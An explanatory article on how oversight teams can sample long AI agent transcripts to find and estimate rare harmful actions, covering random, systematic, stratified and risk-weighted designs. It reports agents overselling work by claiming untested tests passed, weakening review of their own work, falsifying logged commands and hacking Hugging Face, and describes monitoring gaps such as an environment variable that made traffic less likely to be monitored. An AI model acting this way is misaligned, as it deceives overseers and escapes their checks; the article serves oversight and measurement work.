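# Sampling long AI agent transcripts to find rare harmful actions

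## What are reviewers looking for, and why can they not read everything?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps. It reasons in writing, runs a command or uses another tool, reads the result and continues. Companies use agents to write and test software, and AI developers also use them internally for research and for training new models. Each run leaves a written record. Oversight teams read these records to check for harmful actions, such as copying private data to an outside server, switching off a security control or sabotaging the assigned work. Most runs contain no harmful actions, and when one does occur, it may take up a few lines in a record as long as several novels. A large developer accumulates millions of records, so a team has to pick a small part to read carefully and draw conclusions about the rest. Statisticians and ecologists have worked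 on similar problems for decades, since rare plants and animals also live in areas too large to search in full.

### Transcripts, windows and episodes

A transcript is the full record of the messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one agent run. A deployment, such as a company's internal coding assistant, produces many transcripts. A window is a short consecutive stretch of a transcript that a reviewer examines as one unit. Each window holds a few actions, such as a file edit or a single command. A harmful episode is an unbroken sequence of windows in which the agent takes a harmful action.

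A harmful episode can be confined to a single command. One test in *Classifier context rot*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, added a malicious instruction to one command in an ordinary coding transcript. The instruction either sent the user's data to an outside web address or downloaded and ran a script. A reviewer who happened to read that part of the transcript would have a fair chance of noticing it.

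Other harms can't be recognised from a single part of the transcript. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, counts an agent as overselling its work if, for instance, it reports that all tests pass when it never ran them. The window with the false report looks just like a window with a true one, because the evidence is that no test run appears anywhere before it. To judge such a case, the reviewer has to read the whole transcript, or at least search back through it, which is far more work.

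What counts as the transcript is partly a choice, because agents delegate work to other agents, called sub-agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning research run in which the main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. The run generated about 13 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes, each roughly three-quarters of an English word). The sub-agents' work produced 89% of them, which a team would miss if it read only the main agent's log. The paper lists the unit of analysis among the choices that can lead analysts to different findings from the same logs, which is a good reason to fix the unit before anyone starts reading.

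Coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, according to *Classifier context rot*. Many of the much larger figures in circulation measure computation and are a poor guide to how much there is to read. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents several hours, the median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of those tokens. Most of the rest were repeats of earlier context, which the software around the model sends again with every call but a reviewer has to read only once.

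In March 2026, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it monitors its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, OpenAI's word for runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, which is fewer than one per 10,000 runs. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The alert rate doesn't measure how often agents caused harm, because many alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and the count leaves out anything the system missed.

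### Catching, estimating and bounding

The transcripts a team should read depend on what it wants to learn, and "checking the logs" can mean three different things.

Reviewers may want to catch incidents. If so, they need to produce a list of cases that need a response, soon enough for the response to matter. They should read wherever harm seems likely, and they can follow tips and hunches. Nobody needs to know afterwards how likely a given transcript was to be selected for review.

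Estimating how often incidents occur is a different task from finding them. The aim is to estimate prevalence, the true share of transcripts or windows that contain harm, and selecting them on hunches biases the estimate. If reviewers pick the hundred most suspicious transcripts and find harm in thirty, the 30% applies only to those hundred. An estimate for the whole collection requires every unit to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and random selection is the simplest way to ensure this. METR, an independent evaluator, used it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The investigators drew 30 agent runs at random and found that 9 had at some point taken on assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. This gave them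 some indication of how far that agent's influence reached, which a collection of striking examples would not have provided.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also estimates rates of misalignment. It found severe monitor evasion, where an agent weakens review of its work without permission, in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset, and severe overselling in 1.8%. These rates describe only that dataset. The study warns against using them to rank AI models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its cheating monitor against examples that staff had identified by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

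Finally, a team may want to support a claim that harm is rarer than some bound, such as one in 1,000 transcripts. Such a claim often rests on a sample in which reviewers found nothing. Its strength then depends on how many units they read, how they chose them, and how likely they were to recognise harm when they read it (the detection probability). OpenAI's tens of millions of runs without a top-level alert would support an extremely tight bound if the detection probability were known and high, but the public evidence on it is thin. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases.

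A single sample can serve more than one of these aims, but it seldom serves all of them well. A team that reviews only transcripts from the riskiest tenth may catch most of the incidents but have no evidence about the other nine-tenths.

### Why a monitor on everything is not enough

A monitor is an AI model or other automatic detector that scores or flags agent activity. Sampling can still be useful when a monitor can process every transcript, because the monitors a company can afford to run everywhere are usually not the ones it would trust most. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that running all traffic through the most capable monitors is very costly, so developers often apply cheaper ones broadly and keep the stronger ones for riskier activity. OpenAI likewise sends its more serious alerts to human teams.

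Even after an inexpensive monitor has flagged suspicious transcripts, reviewers need to read carefully from both the flagged and unflagged groups. Some flags are false alarms, and the unflagged group contains whatever the monitor missed, which tends to be more when transcripts are long. To estimate how much it missed, reviewers have to sample unflagged transcripts and check them more accurately than the monitor did. They therefore still have to choose what to read, although the monitor changes which transcripts are worth reading first.

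Careful review is expensive even for people with unusual resources. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and a message board where agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models, or about $300 per transcript, and METR says they still had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Routine review should cost much less, since the $400,000 also covered experiments and work on the message board. But even at $3 per transcript, reviewing ten million transcripts would cost $30 million.

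Human review time is harder to increase than computing power. Pilditch and colleagues observe that it cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. AI assistance helps, but an AI judge produces still more text to interpret, and its mistakes can be difficult to verify. For all these reasons, a team works with a review budget, which is the number of windows it can have a strong model or a person review carefully.

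### Activity that never enters the frame

The sampling frame is the list of all activity from which a team can draw a sample. The team cannot find harm in activity missing from this list, however many windows it reads, so a finding of "no harm" applies only to activity on the list.

Such gaps do occur. In March 2026 METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found it did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed all calls to sub-agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, was enough to make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, but the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity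 tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

The records can also be incomplete or false. Charnock and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of agent activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts, because containers (the sealed environments the agents worked in) had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had in places made the record show a different command from the one they ran. A false entry is in one way worse than a missing one, because a reviewer can sample exactly the right window and read a harmless command.

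A random sample can include transcripts that no monitor processed, as long as they were stored. If a team samples only from what the monitors processed, it will miss these transcripts. A team does better to build its sampling frame from the fullest log of agent activity it can get, and to check that log against an independent source such as computing bills or access records.

Outsiders can't judge any of this unless companies publish it. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment. Separate figures are important because an overall figure doesn't show where the gaps are. OpenAI's overall figure was very high, but the gap that mattered covered a particular set of tests. A small overall gap can also leave many runs unmonitored, since a thousandth of tens of millions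 of runs is tens of thousands.

GovAI's other recommendations concern activity that the monitors do cover. Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain a harmful action. GovAI wants them to report how many of these attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers then escalate, and how long detection takes. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because the reported fractions mean little otherwise. As far as GovAI was aware, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about their offline monitoring, which examines actions after the agent has carried them out.

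### A running example

We can compare sampling designs on equal terms by applying them to the same invented case. A developer has 10,000 transcripts, each 200 windows long, with about 2,500 tokens per window. Twenty of the transcripts contain one harmful episode each, and every episode lasts 5 consecutive windows. Reviewers can read 20,000 windows in total.

| | Transcripts | Windows |
|---|---|---|
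| Whole collection | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Containing harm | 20 | 100 |
| Prevalence | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| Review budget | 100, if read in full | 20,000 (1%) |

The harmful episode takes up 2.5% of the text in a harmful transcript, so the same harm is forty times more prevalent when counted by transcript than by window. A rate is therefore close to meaningless without knowing whether it counts transcripts or windows.

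These numbers are illustrative, but they are plausible. A 500,000-token transcript is ordinary for a coding agent. A prevalence of 0.2% is about a tenth of the rate that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found for each of its two severe behaviours, and at least twenty times the rate of moderate alerts at OpenAI. The example ignores some complications of real collections, where transcripts vary in length, one run may contain several episodes, and some activity is missing from the sampling frame.

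If a person needs five minutes to review each window, the team's budget of 20,000 windows would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one reviewer's working year. Reviewing the whole collection would take a hundred such years. The team can use its budget to read 100 transcripts in full, two windows from every transcript, or anything in between.

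## How much can a uniform random check find?

A uniform random check gives every unit in the sampling frame the same chance of review, regardless of what the agent was doing or how suspicious it looked. The team doesn't need a theory about where harm occurs, and a more complex design is worth the extra work only if it performs better. How much harm the check finds depends on how common harm is, how many units the team reads, and whether it reads scattered windows or whole transcripts.

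### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose a collection has N windows, of which K are harmful, and reviewers read n different windows drawn at random. The first window is harmless with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, N − 1 windows remain, of which N − K − 1 are harmless, so the second is harmless with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of these n fractions is the chance that the whole sample is harmless. Subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one hit:

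P = 1 − [(N − K)/N] × [(N − K − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

This is the hypergeometric formula, and it is exact. When the sample is a small part of the collection, every fraction is close to 1 − θ, where θ = K/N is the prevalence, and the formula simplifies to:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − θ)^n

In the running example, θ is 1 in 20,000 and n is 20,000. The approximation gives a 0.632 chance of at least one hit, and the exact formula gives 0.634. A reviewer could therefore spend a working year on these windows and still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20 episodes. Raising the chance of a hit to 95% would take about 60,000 windows, three times the budget.

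The size of the collection hardly affects how many units need to be checked. *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys* (Lázaro, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) advises European governments on searching for plant pests. To have a 95% chance of detecting a pest on 1% of plants, with a method that recognises 80% of infested plants, inspectors need to check 370 plants out of 15,000 or 373 out of 60,000. A report that reviewers checked 1% of all activity is therefore not very informative on its own. The chance of finding a harmful unit depends mainly on nθ, the average number of harmful units in the sample, which is exactly one in the running example.

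The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful window. If the reviewer recognises a harmful window with probability p, each sampled window produces a finding with probability pθ, and the chance of at least one finding becomes 1 − (1 − pθ)^n. At an illustrative p of 0.7, that chance falls from 0.63 to 0.50 in the running example. A team has to measure p separately, but raising it can reduce the sample needed. In one of Lázaro and colleagues' examples, raising the detection probability from 56% to 81% cuts the required sample from 533 plants to 368.

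### Three ways to spend the budget

The team in the running example can draw its 20,000 windows at random from the whole collection, read 100 randomly chosen transcripts in full, or take every 100th window of every transcript, starting at a random point in each. All three designs give every window a 1% chance of review. The table shows calculated results, assuming reviewers recognise all the harm they read.

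| Design | Chance of finding at least one episode | Episodes found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 random windows | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 100 whole transcripts | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Every 100th window of every transcript | 0.64 | 1.0 |

If a check samples 1% of windows at random, its chance of missing all five windows of an episode is 0.99^5, or 0.951. It therefore has a 4.9% chance of finding each episode, and it finds an average of 0.98 episodes out of 20. If it samples 1% of whole transcripts instead, its chance of selecting at least one of the 20 harmful transcripts is 1 − 0.99^20, or 0.18.

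On average, each design shows reviewers exactly one harmful window. When reviewers read whole transcripts, they usually see no harmful windows and occasionally see all five from the same episode. Once they have found the first, the other four add little.

Auditors have this problem with what they call block samples. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, gives the example of an auditor who checks every payment voucher from three days of the year. The sample contains only three units out of 250 business days, no matter how many vouchers the auditor checks, and the guide describes so few blocks as generally inadequate. By the same logic, 100 whole transcripts are closer to 100 observations than to 20,000.

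Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and gives the usual approximation for groups of equal size:

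design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of windows read per transcript and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that lies between transcripts. When harm is rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second window from the same transcript is harmful, given that the first one is. In the running example, four of the other 199 windows in a harmful transcript are also harmful, so ρ is about 0.02. Even with ρ this small, the design effect is almost 5 when m = 200. The 20,000 windows are therefore equivalent to about 4,000 random ones, and putting n = 4,000 into the hit formula gives 0.18 again.

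Design effects of this size occur in real data from language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, about 20 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 responses are equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

Reading whole transcripts still has some advantages. Reviewers can recognise harms that aren't visible in any single window, such as a false report that tests passed. They also get several chances to notice an episode. At p = 0.7, they would miss it in all five windows only 0.2% of the time if the misses were independent, so the figure of 0.18 would barely change. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a reviewer who misunderstands the first step of an attack may well misunderstand the rest. If every episode lasted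 a single window, all three designs would have the same 0.18 chance of a hit.

Scattered windows are also harder to understand out of context. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading, for example, five turns before and after a moment of interest. If the team had to read five windows on either side of each one it drew, the budget would cover only about 1,800 blocks. The chance that at least one block overlapped an episode would be 0.24, not much higher than for whole transcripts. Scattering helps only if reviewers can judge a window from a brief summary of the task, or from context that is quick to read.

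Choosing between reading whole runs and sampling individual steps matters less when runs are short. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, human experts checked 313 sampled runs containing 3,487 steps, about 10% of the eligible total. These runs averaged 11 steps, so with ρ = 0.02, reading them whole would give a design effect of only 1.2.

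### How spacing sets the odds

Taking every 100th window is systematic sampling, in which the team picks a random starting point and then selects windows at a fixed interval. If the interval is k windows and an episode lasts L windows, L of the k possible starting points catch the episode. The chance of catching it is therefore L/k, and the team is certain to catch it once L reaches k. With an interval of 100, a five-window episode has a 5% chance of being caught. Systematic sampling is slightly more likely to catch a short episode than choosing windows at random, because it never samples the same short episode twice.

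If a team reads every 100th window from a random starting point, it has a 50% chance of finding a harmful episode that spans 50 windows, but only a 1% chance of finding a malicious instruction hidden in one command. The episodes it finds will therefore be longer on average than those that occurred, so it shouldn't conclude from them that agents rarely do harm in a single step.

A team can also sample fewer transcripts at a shorter interval. Reading every fifth window of 500 random transcripts uses the same 20,000 windows and is certain to catch any five-window episode in those transcripts. The overall chance of a hit is again 0.64, but reviewers have to understand only 500 tasks instead of 10,000. For longer episodes, though, sampling the whole collection works better. If episodes lasted 20 windows, the 500-transcript plan would still have a 5% chance of catching each one, while reading every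 100th window of the whole collection would have a 20% chance.

Sampling at regular intervals is risky when the material has a regular pattern. AICPA describes a payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. An auditor who takes every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none. The same problem could arise with transcripts if harm tends to occur at a particular stage, such as the final report. Suppose all 20 episodes occupied the last five windows of their transcripts. With one starting point for the whole collection, the team would have a 5% chance of finding all 20 and a 95% chance of finding none. Drawing a new starting point for each transcript restores the 64% chance of finding at least one.

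### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers find nothing, they can ask how common harm could be without making that result surprising. The usual threshold is 5%, so they look for the prevalence at which a clean sample would occur one time in twenty:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on prevalence is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an inspection detects a problem with probability p, the bound becomes about 3/(np). For 100 clean inspections at 80% sensitivity, this formula gives 3.75%, and Lázaro and colleagues calculate 3.7%.

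For 20,000 clean windows, the bound is 3 in 20,000. The result is therefore consistent with up to about 300 harmful windows in the collection of two million, or about 430 if p = 0.7. The true number is 100.

The bound on harmful transcripts depends more heavily on the design. After 100 clean whole transcripts, as many as 300 of the 10,000 could contain harm. For the two scattered designs the bound is about 60, but only if every harmful episode lasts five windows. In that case, checking every 100th window detects a harmful transcript with probability 0.05, and 3/(10,000 × 0.05) is 0.6%, or 60 transcripts. If episodes could be as short as one window, that probability would fall to 0.01 and the bound would return to 300. Lázaro and colleagues use a similar method for fields of crops. They first calculate the chance of finding the pest in an infested field, then use it as the detection probability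 for fields.

To support the stricter claim that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 contains harm, the team would need 3,000 clean transcripts under the rule of three. The exact formula reduces this to about 2,600 because the sample is a large part of the collection. Reading that many in full would take 26 times the team's budget.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind by dividing its probability under a higher rate of harm by its probability under a lower one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. For 520 clean test prompts and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Kaur obtains 0.77. The same formula gives 0.61 for 20,000 clean windows and rates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000, so someone who had considered those two rates equally likely should still put a 38% probability on the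 higher one. Clean results are much stronger evidence about common harms. Kaur calculates that 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds of a 1 in 100 rate, relative to a 1 in 200 rate, tenfold.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. If a team finds no harm in 1,000 transcripts from one deployment and none in 100 from another, the upper bounds are 0.3% and 3%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from how many transcripts the team read, so it isn't evidence that the second deployment is more dangerous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability distribution for the rate based on existing knowledge and updates it with the sample. However, the result depends on the starting distribution,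 and even distributions meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when the count is zero.

When a developer reports a result of zero, readers need to know how the developer obtained it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero results, points out that "0%" does not establish a count of zero unless the developer gives the denominator or the rounding rule. Even an actual count is hard to interpret without the sampling rule and a definition of the target behaviour. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, which are not equivalent to the same number of independent trials.

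### Zero-failure samples in auditing

Financial auditors routinely test samples in which they expect no failures, a method the AICPA calls discovery sampling. They check whether staff followed a control, such as approving an invoice before payment, and call each failure to do so a deviation. The AICPA's tables require 59 items with no deviations to rule out a deviation rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and 149 to rule out a rate of 2%. These numbers follow from the hit formula, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

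The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), published for audits of federal agencies, still uses samples of this kind. At a tolerable rate of 5%, auditors need 45 clean items for 90% confidence and 58 for 95%. If they have already judged the controls over legal compliance to be effective, they may accept 80% confidence and check only 32.

An oversight team that used the auditors' sample size and read 59 whole transcripts would have an 11% chance of finding at least one of the 20 harmful ones. Auditors can tolerate a 5% deviation rate because a missing signature often leaves the accounts correct, and because they gather other evidence about the same controls. A company is unlikely to tolerate agents that sabotage one task in twenty.

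Some of the auditors' rules are more useful here than their sample sizes. GAO tells auditors to count a selected item as a deviation if they cannot examine it by the planned method or a suitable alternative. An oversight team following this rule would treat a transcript with missing records as a possible case of harm, so that lost data could not make a sample appear free of harm.

GAO also warns against enlarging a sample after an unwelcome result and then judging it by the ordinary tables. Under its table, a sample of 78 items with one deviation passes if the auditor planned to check 78 from the start. If the auditor instead plans to check 45, finds one deviation, and checks 33 more to try to meet the 78-item standard, the risk of error rises. A set of records with a true deviation rate of 5% would then pass about 14% of the time instead of the intended 10%, because it could pass at either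 45 or 78 items.

### Stratified samples and unexpected harms

A uniform sample can, by chance, contain very little from a particular deployment. Stratified random sampling prevents this by dividing the frame into groups, or strata, such as deployments, AI models or transcript lengths, and drawing at random from each. If the team takes the same fraction of every stratum, each window still has an equal chance of review. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends sampling across transcript lengths because patterns of behaviour may differ substantially between them. It also suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. The middle windows of those transcripts then have no chance of selection, so the result cannot support a bound for the whole frame.

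Sampling the same fraction of every stratum barely changes the chance of a hit, because the sample still contains 1% of the harmful windows on average. Drawing separate conclusions about each stratum requires far more reading. If the running example covered ten equal deployments and the team found nothing in 2,000 windows from each, up to 300 harmful windows could remain in any one of them. The bound for all ten together is also 300, because 3,000 harmful windows across the ten would almost certainly have produced a hit.

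Uniform checks are most valuable when nobody knows what the harm will look like, because an action that resembles routine work is as likely to be selected as an obvious attack. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop on behalf of users, drew 200 runs uniformly at random to look for recurring behaviours. It then tested these in controlled experiments rather than relying on how often they appeared in the sample. A sample of 200 runs has an 87% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, but only an 18% chance of including one that occurs in 1 run per 1,000.

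The same limitation affects teams that need examples of harm, such as to test a monitor. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers wanted 100 human-verified violations to measure how many their automatic scanner caught. They expected a simple random sample to contain too few, so they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This gave flagged transcripts a higher chance of selection wherever flags were rare. They still struggled to reach 100, and their estimates of the scanner's detection probability had wide confidence intervals.

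## What is gained and lost by checking the riskiest activity first?

Nearly all the windows reviewed in a uniform check are harmless. If a team has a risk score for every window, a quick prediction of how likely it is to contain harm, the team can find far more harm by concentrating on high-scoring windows. What the team can then conclude about the rest of the collection depends on how likely the low-scoring windows still are to be selected.

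Risk scores now take little computation to produce. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude assess each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. Claude has already processed the conversation, so it only has to write a few more tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

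The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both missed. The method looks for misuse by users, and a team worried instead about the agent's own conduct may not want to rely on the agent's assessment of itself.

### Reading only the top scores

The simplest way to use risk scores is to sort the windows and read from the top until the budget runs out. In the running example, suppose the top-scored 1% of windows contains 16 of the 20 harmful episodes whole, and the other four lie entirely outside it. Catching 80% of episodes in 1% of windows is roughly what Zhang and colleagues report for conversations. Reading those 20,000 windows finds all 16 episodes, while a uniform random sample of the same size finds 0.98 on average.

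Few methods catch more incidents than checking the riskiest windows first, but the results can't be used to estimate how many incidents are in the other 1.98 million windows, because none of those could have been selected. They contain four more episodes, but if they contained 400, the reviewers would still read the same 20,000 windows and report the same result.

The cut-off score can also be fairly arbitrary. Olickel (2026), in *Models watching models*, used a fast classifier to score 220,297 real tool calls by AI agents. It flagged the 3,814 calls (1.73%) that scored at least 0.5. Another 8,191 scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would have about tripled the number of calls to read. Olickel found the classifier useful but wouldn't trust it to secure agents' work.

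### Correcting for unequal chances

A team can favour risky windows and still estimate prevalence if it draws windows at random and gives those with higher risk scores a better chance. If the probability is proportional to the score, a window with twice the score is twice as likely to be selected at each draw. Because this over-represents risky windows, the team divides each finding by its window's chance of being drawn, so findings from windows that were less likely to be drawn count for more.

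Suppose a collection has only five windows, two of them harmful:

| Window | Risk score | Chance per draw (p) | Harmful? | Value if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | Yes | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | No | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | Yes | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0 |

The team makes m draws and returns each window to the pool afterwards. It then estimates the total number of harmful windows, T, by averaging the values it drew:

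T̂ = (1/m) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

Here y is 1 for a harmful window and 0 for a harmless one. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this estimator in 1943. A single draw gives an estimate of 2 with probability 0.5, 10 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is the true number of harmful windows.

The correction works because each harmful window adds 1/p to the total with probability p, so it contributes exactly one on average. This holds even for window D, whose risk score was far too low. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. However, an unbiased estimate is correct only on average over many repeated samples. With two draws, the team in this example has a 16% chance of estimating 0 and a 10% chance of estimating 6.

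In practice, reviewers have no reason to read the same window twice. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator in 1952 that also covers samples without repeats. It uses the inclusion probability π, the chance that a unit appears anywhere in the sample, and counts each selected unit once:

T̂ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

For two draws from the five windows, with the first one returned to the pool, window A has an inclusion probability of 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, and window D has 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Finding A therefore adds 1/0.75, or 1.33, to the estimate and finding D adds 1/0.19, or 5.26, so the estimate again averages 2.

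Both estimators require every window to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. When a team reads only the top-scored windows, those windows have a selection probability of 1 and all the others have 0. The estimate then includes only the harm in the top-scored windows, however much there is in the rest.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has used this approach every day for more than a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail. Pinterest samples posts and other content rather than agent transcripts, but it also has to find rare violations using a score that takes little compute and a limited budget for careful labels.

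The system gives each item a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the item received that day, and s is its risk score. An item's chance of selection at each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk scores affect selection. If both are zero, every item has the same chance. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, only views matter. Pinterest sets both to 1. An oversight team that counts every window equally could set ν to 0, which makes the weight s^γ + ε.

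A higher γ concentrates the sample on high scores. If a team sampled Olickel's tool calls with γ = 1, the flagged calls would take up roughly 4.5% of the draws, compared with 1.73% in a uniform sample. With γ = 4, they would take up about 32%. (These figures treat each call as if it had the middle score of its band in Olickel's chart.)

The small positive number ε gives every item some chance of selection. New content that has no score yet receives a substitute, such as the day's median, so that it can also be sampled. In Pinterest's simulations, ε is one in a million, so an item with a score of 0 would be a million times less likely to be drawn than an equally popular item with a score of 1. A value this small meets the mathematical requirement of a nonzero chance, but in practice the sample would almost never include such an item.

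Pinterest can draw the sample as items stream past, without holding the full list in memory. For each item with weight w, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, which favours high weights. If τ is the largest result it kept, an item's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − e^(−wτ), which the team can use in a Horvitz-Thompson-type estimator. An oversight team could use the same method to select windows as agents produce them.

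A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system estimates the share of views that went to violating content:

θ̂ = Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

The label Y is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The system uses the risk score only to choose which items to sample, never as a label. One daily sample also supports separate estimates by country, part of the site or age of content. An oversight team might similarly want separate rates for each deployment. Measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that relying on user reports would have given Pinterest a different picture of prevalence.

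### Effective sample size and tuning

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Pinterest measures this with Kish's effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

ESS = (Σa)² / Σa²

Here a is the weight of each sampled item in the estimate, which is C/p in Pinterest's case. Ten items with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine of them have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size falls to 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the tenth item.

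To set up the system for a new policy, Pinterest's staff start with the smallest weekly change they want to detect and a rough guess at prevalence, θ₀. These determine how wide the daily confidence interval can be. If h is half that width, the required effective sample size is about 1.96² × θ₀/h². For example, a prevalence of 0.5% and an h of 0.1 percentage points require about 19,200. Staff then run the system for a few days with γ = 0 and with γ = 1, and record the effective sample size, the number of violations found and the width of the interval. Finally, they raise γ to the lowest value that finds enough violations while keeping the effective sample size sufficient.

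By the same formula, a team in the running example would need a uniform sample of about 307,000 windows, 15 times its budget, to estimate the harm's prevalence of 1 in 20,000 to within half its value.

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on a simulated collection of 300,000 items, drawing 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower still, but the effective sample size was only 8% of the actual one. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a handful of extreme weights determined every estimate and the effective sample size was about 1% of the actual one. A team that judged its sampling by the number of violations found would still have preferred this setting, since violations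 made up a fifth of the sample.

In production at Pinterest, using risk scores raised the share of violations in the samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so we can't directly apply these gains to harms as rare as those in agent transcripts.

Risk scores can also become less accurate over time if the content changes and the scoring model doesn't. In the simulation, severe deterioration widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The effective sample size barely changed, even though the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found. Whenever the company updates its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks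 that both give the same prevalence, within sampling error.

### Splitting the budget in the running example

The team in the running example could read a random 15,000 of the 20,000 windows in the top 1% and use its other 5,000 reviews on a random sample of the rest. Each top window then has a 75% chance of being read. Reviewers would miss all five windows of an episode in the top 1% with probability 0.25^5, or about 0.1%, so they would still find about 16 episodes, again assuming that they recognise all the harm they read.

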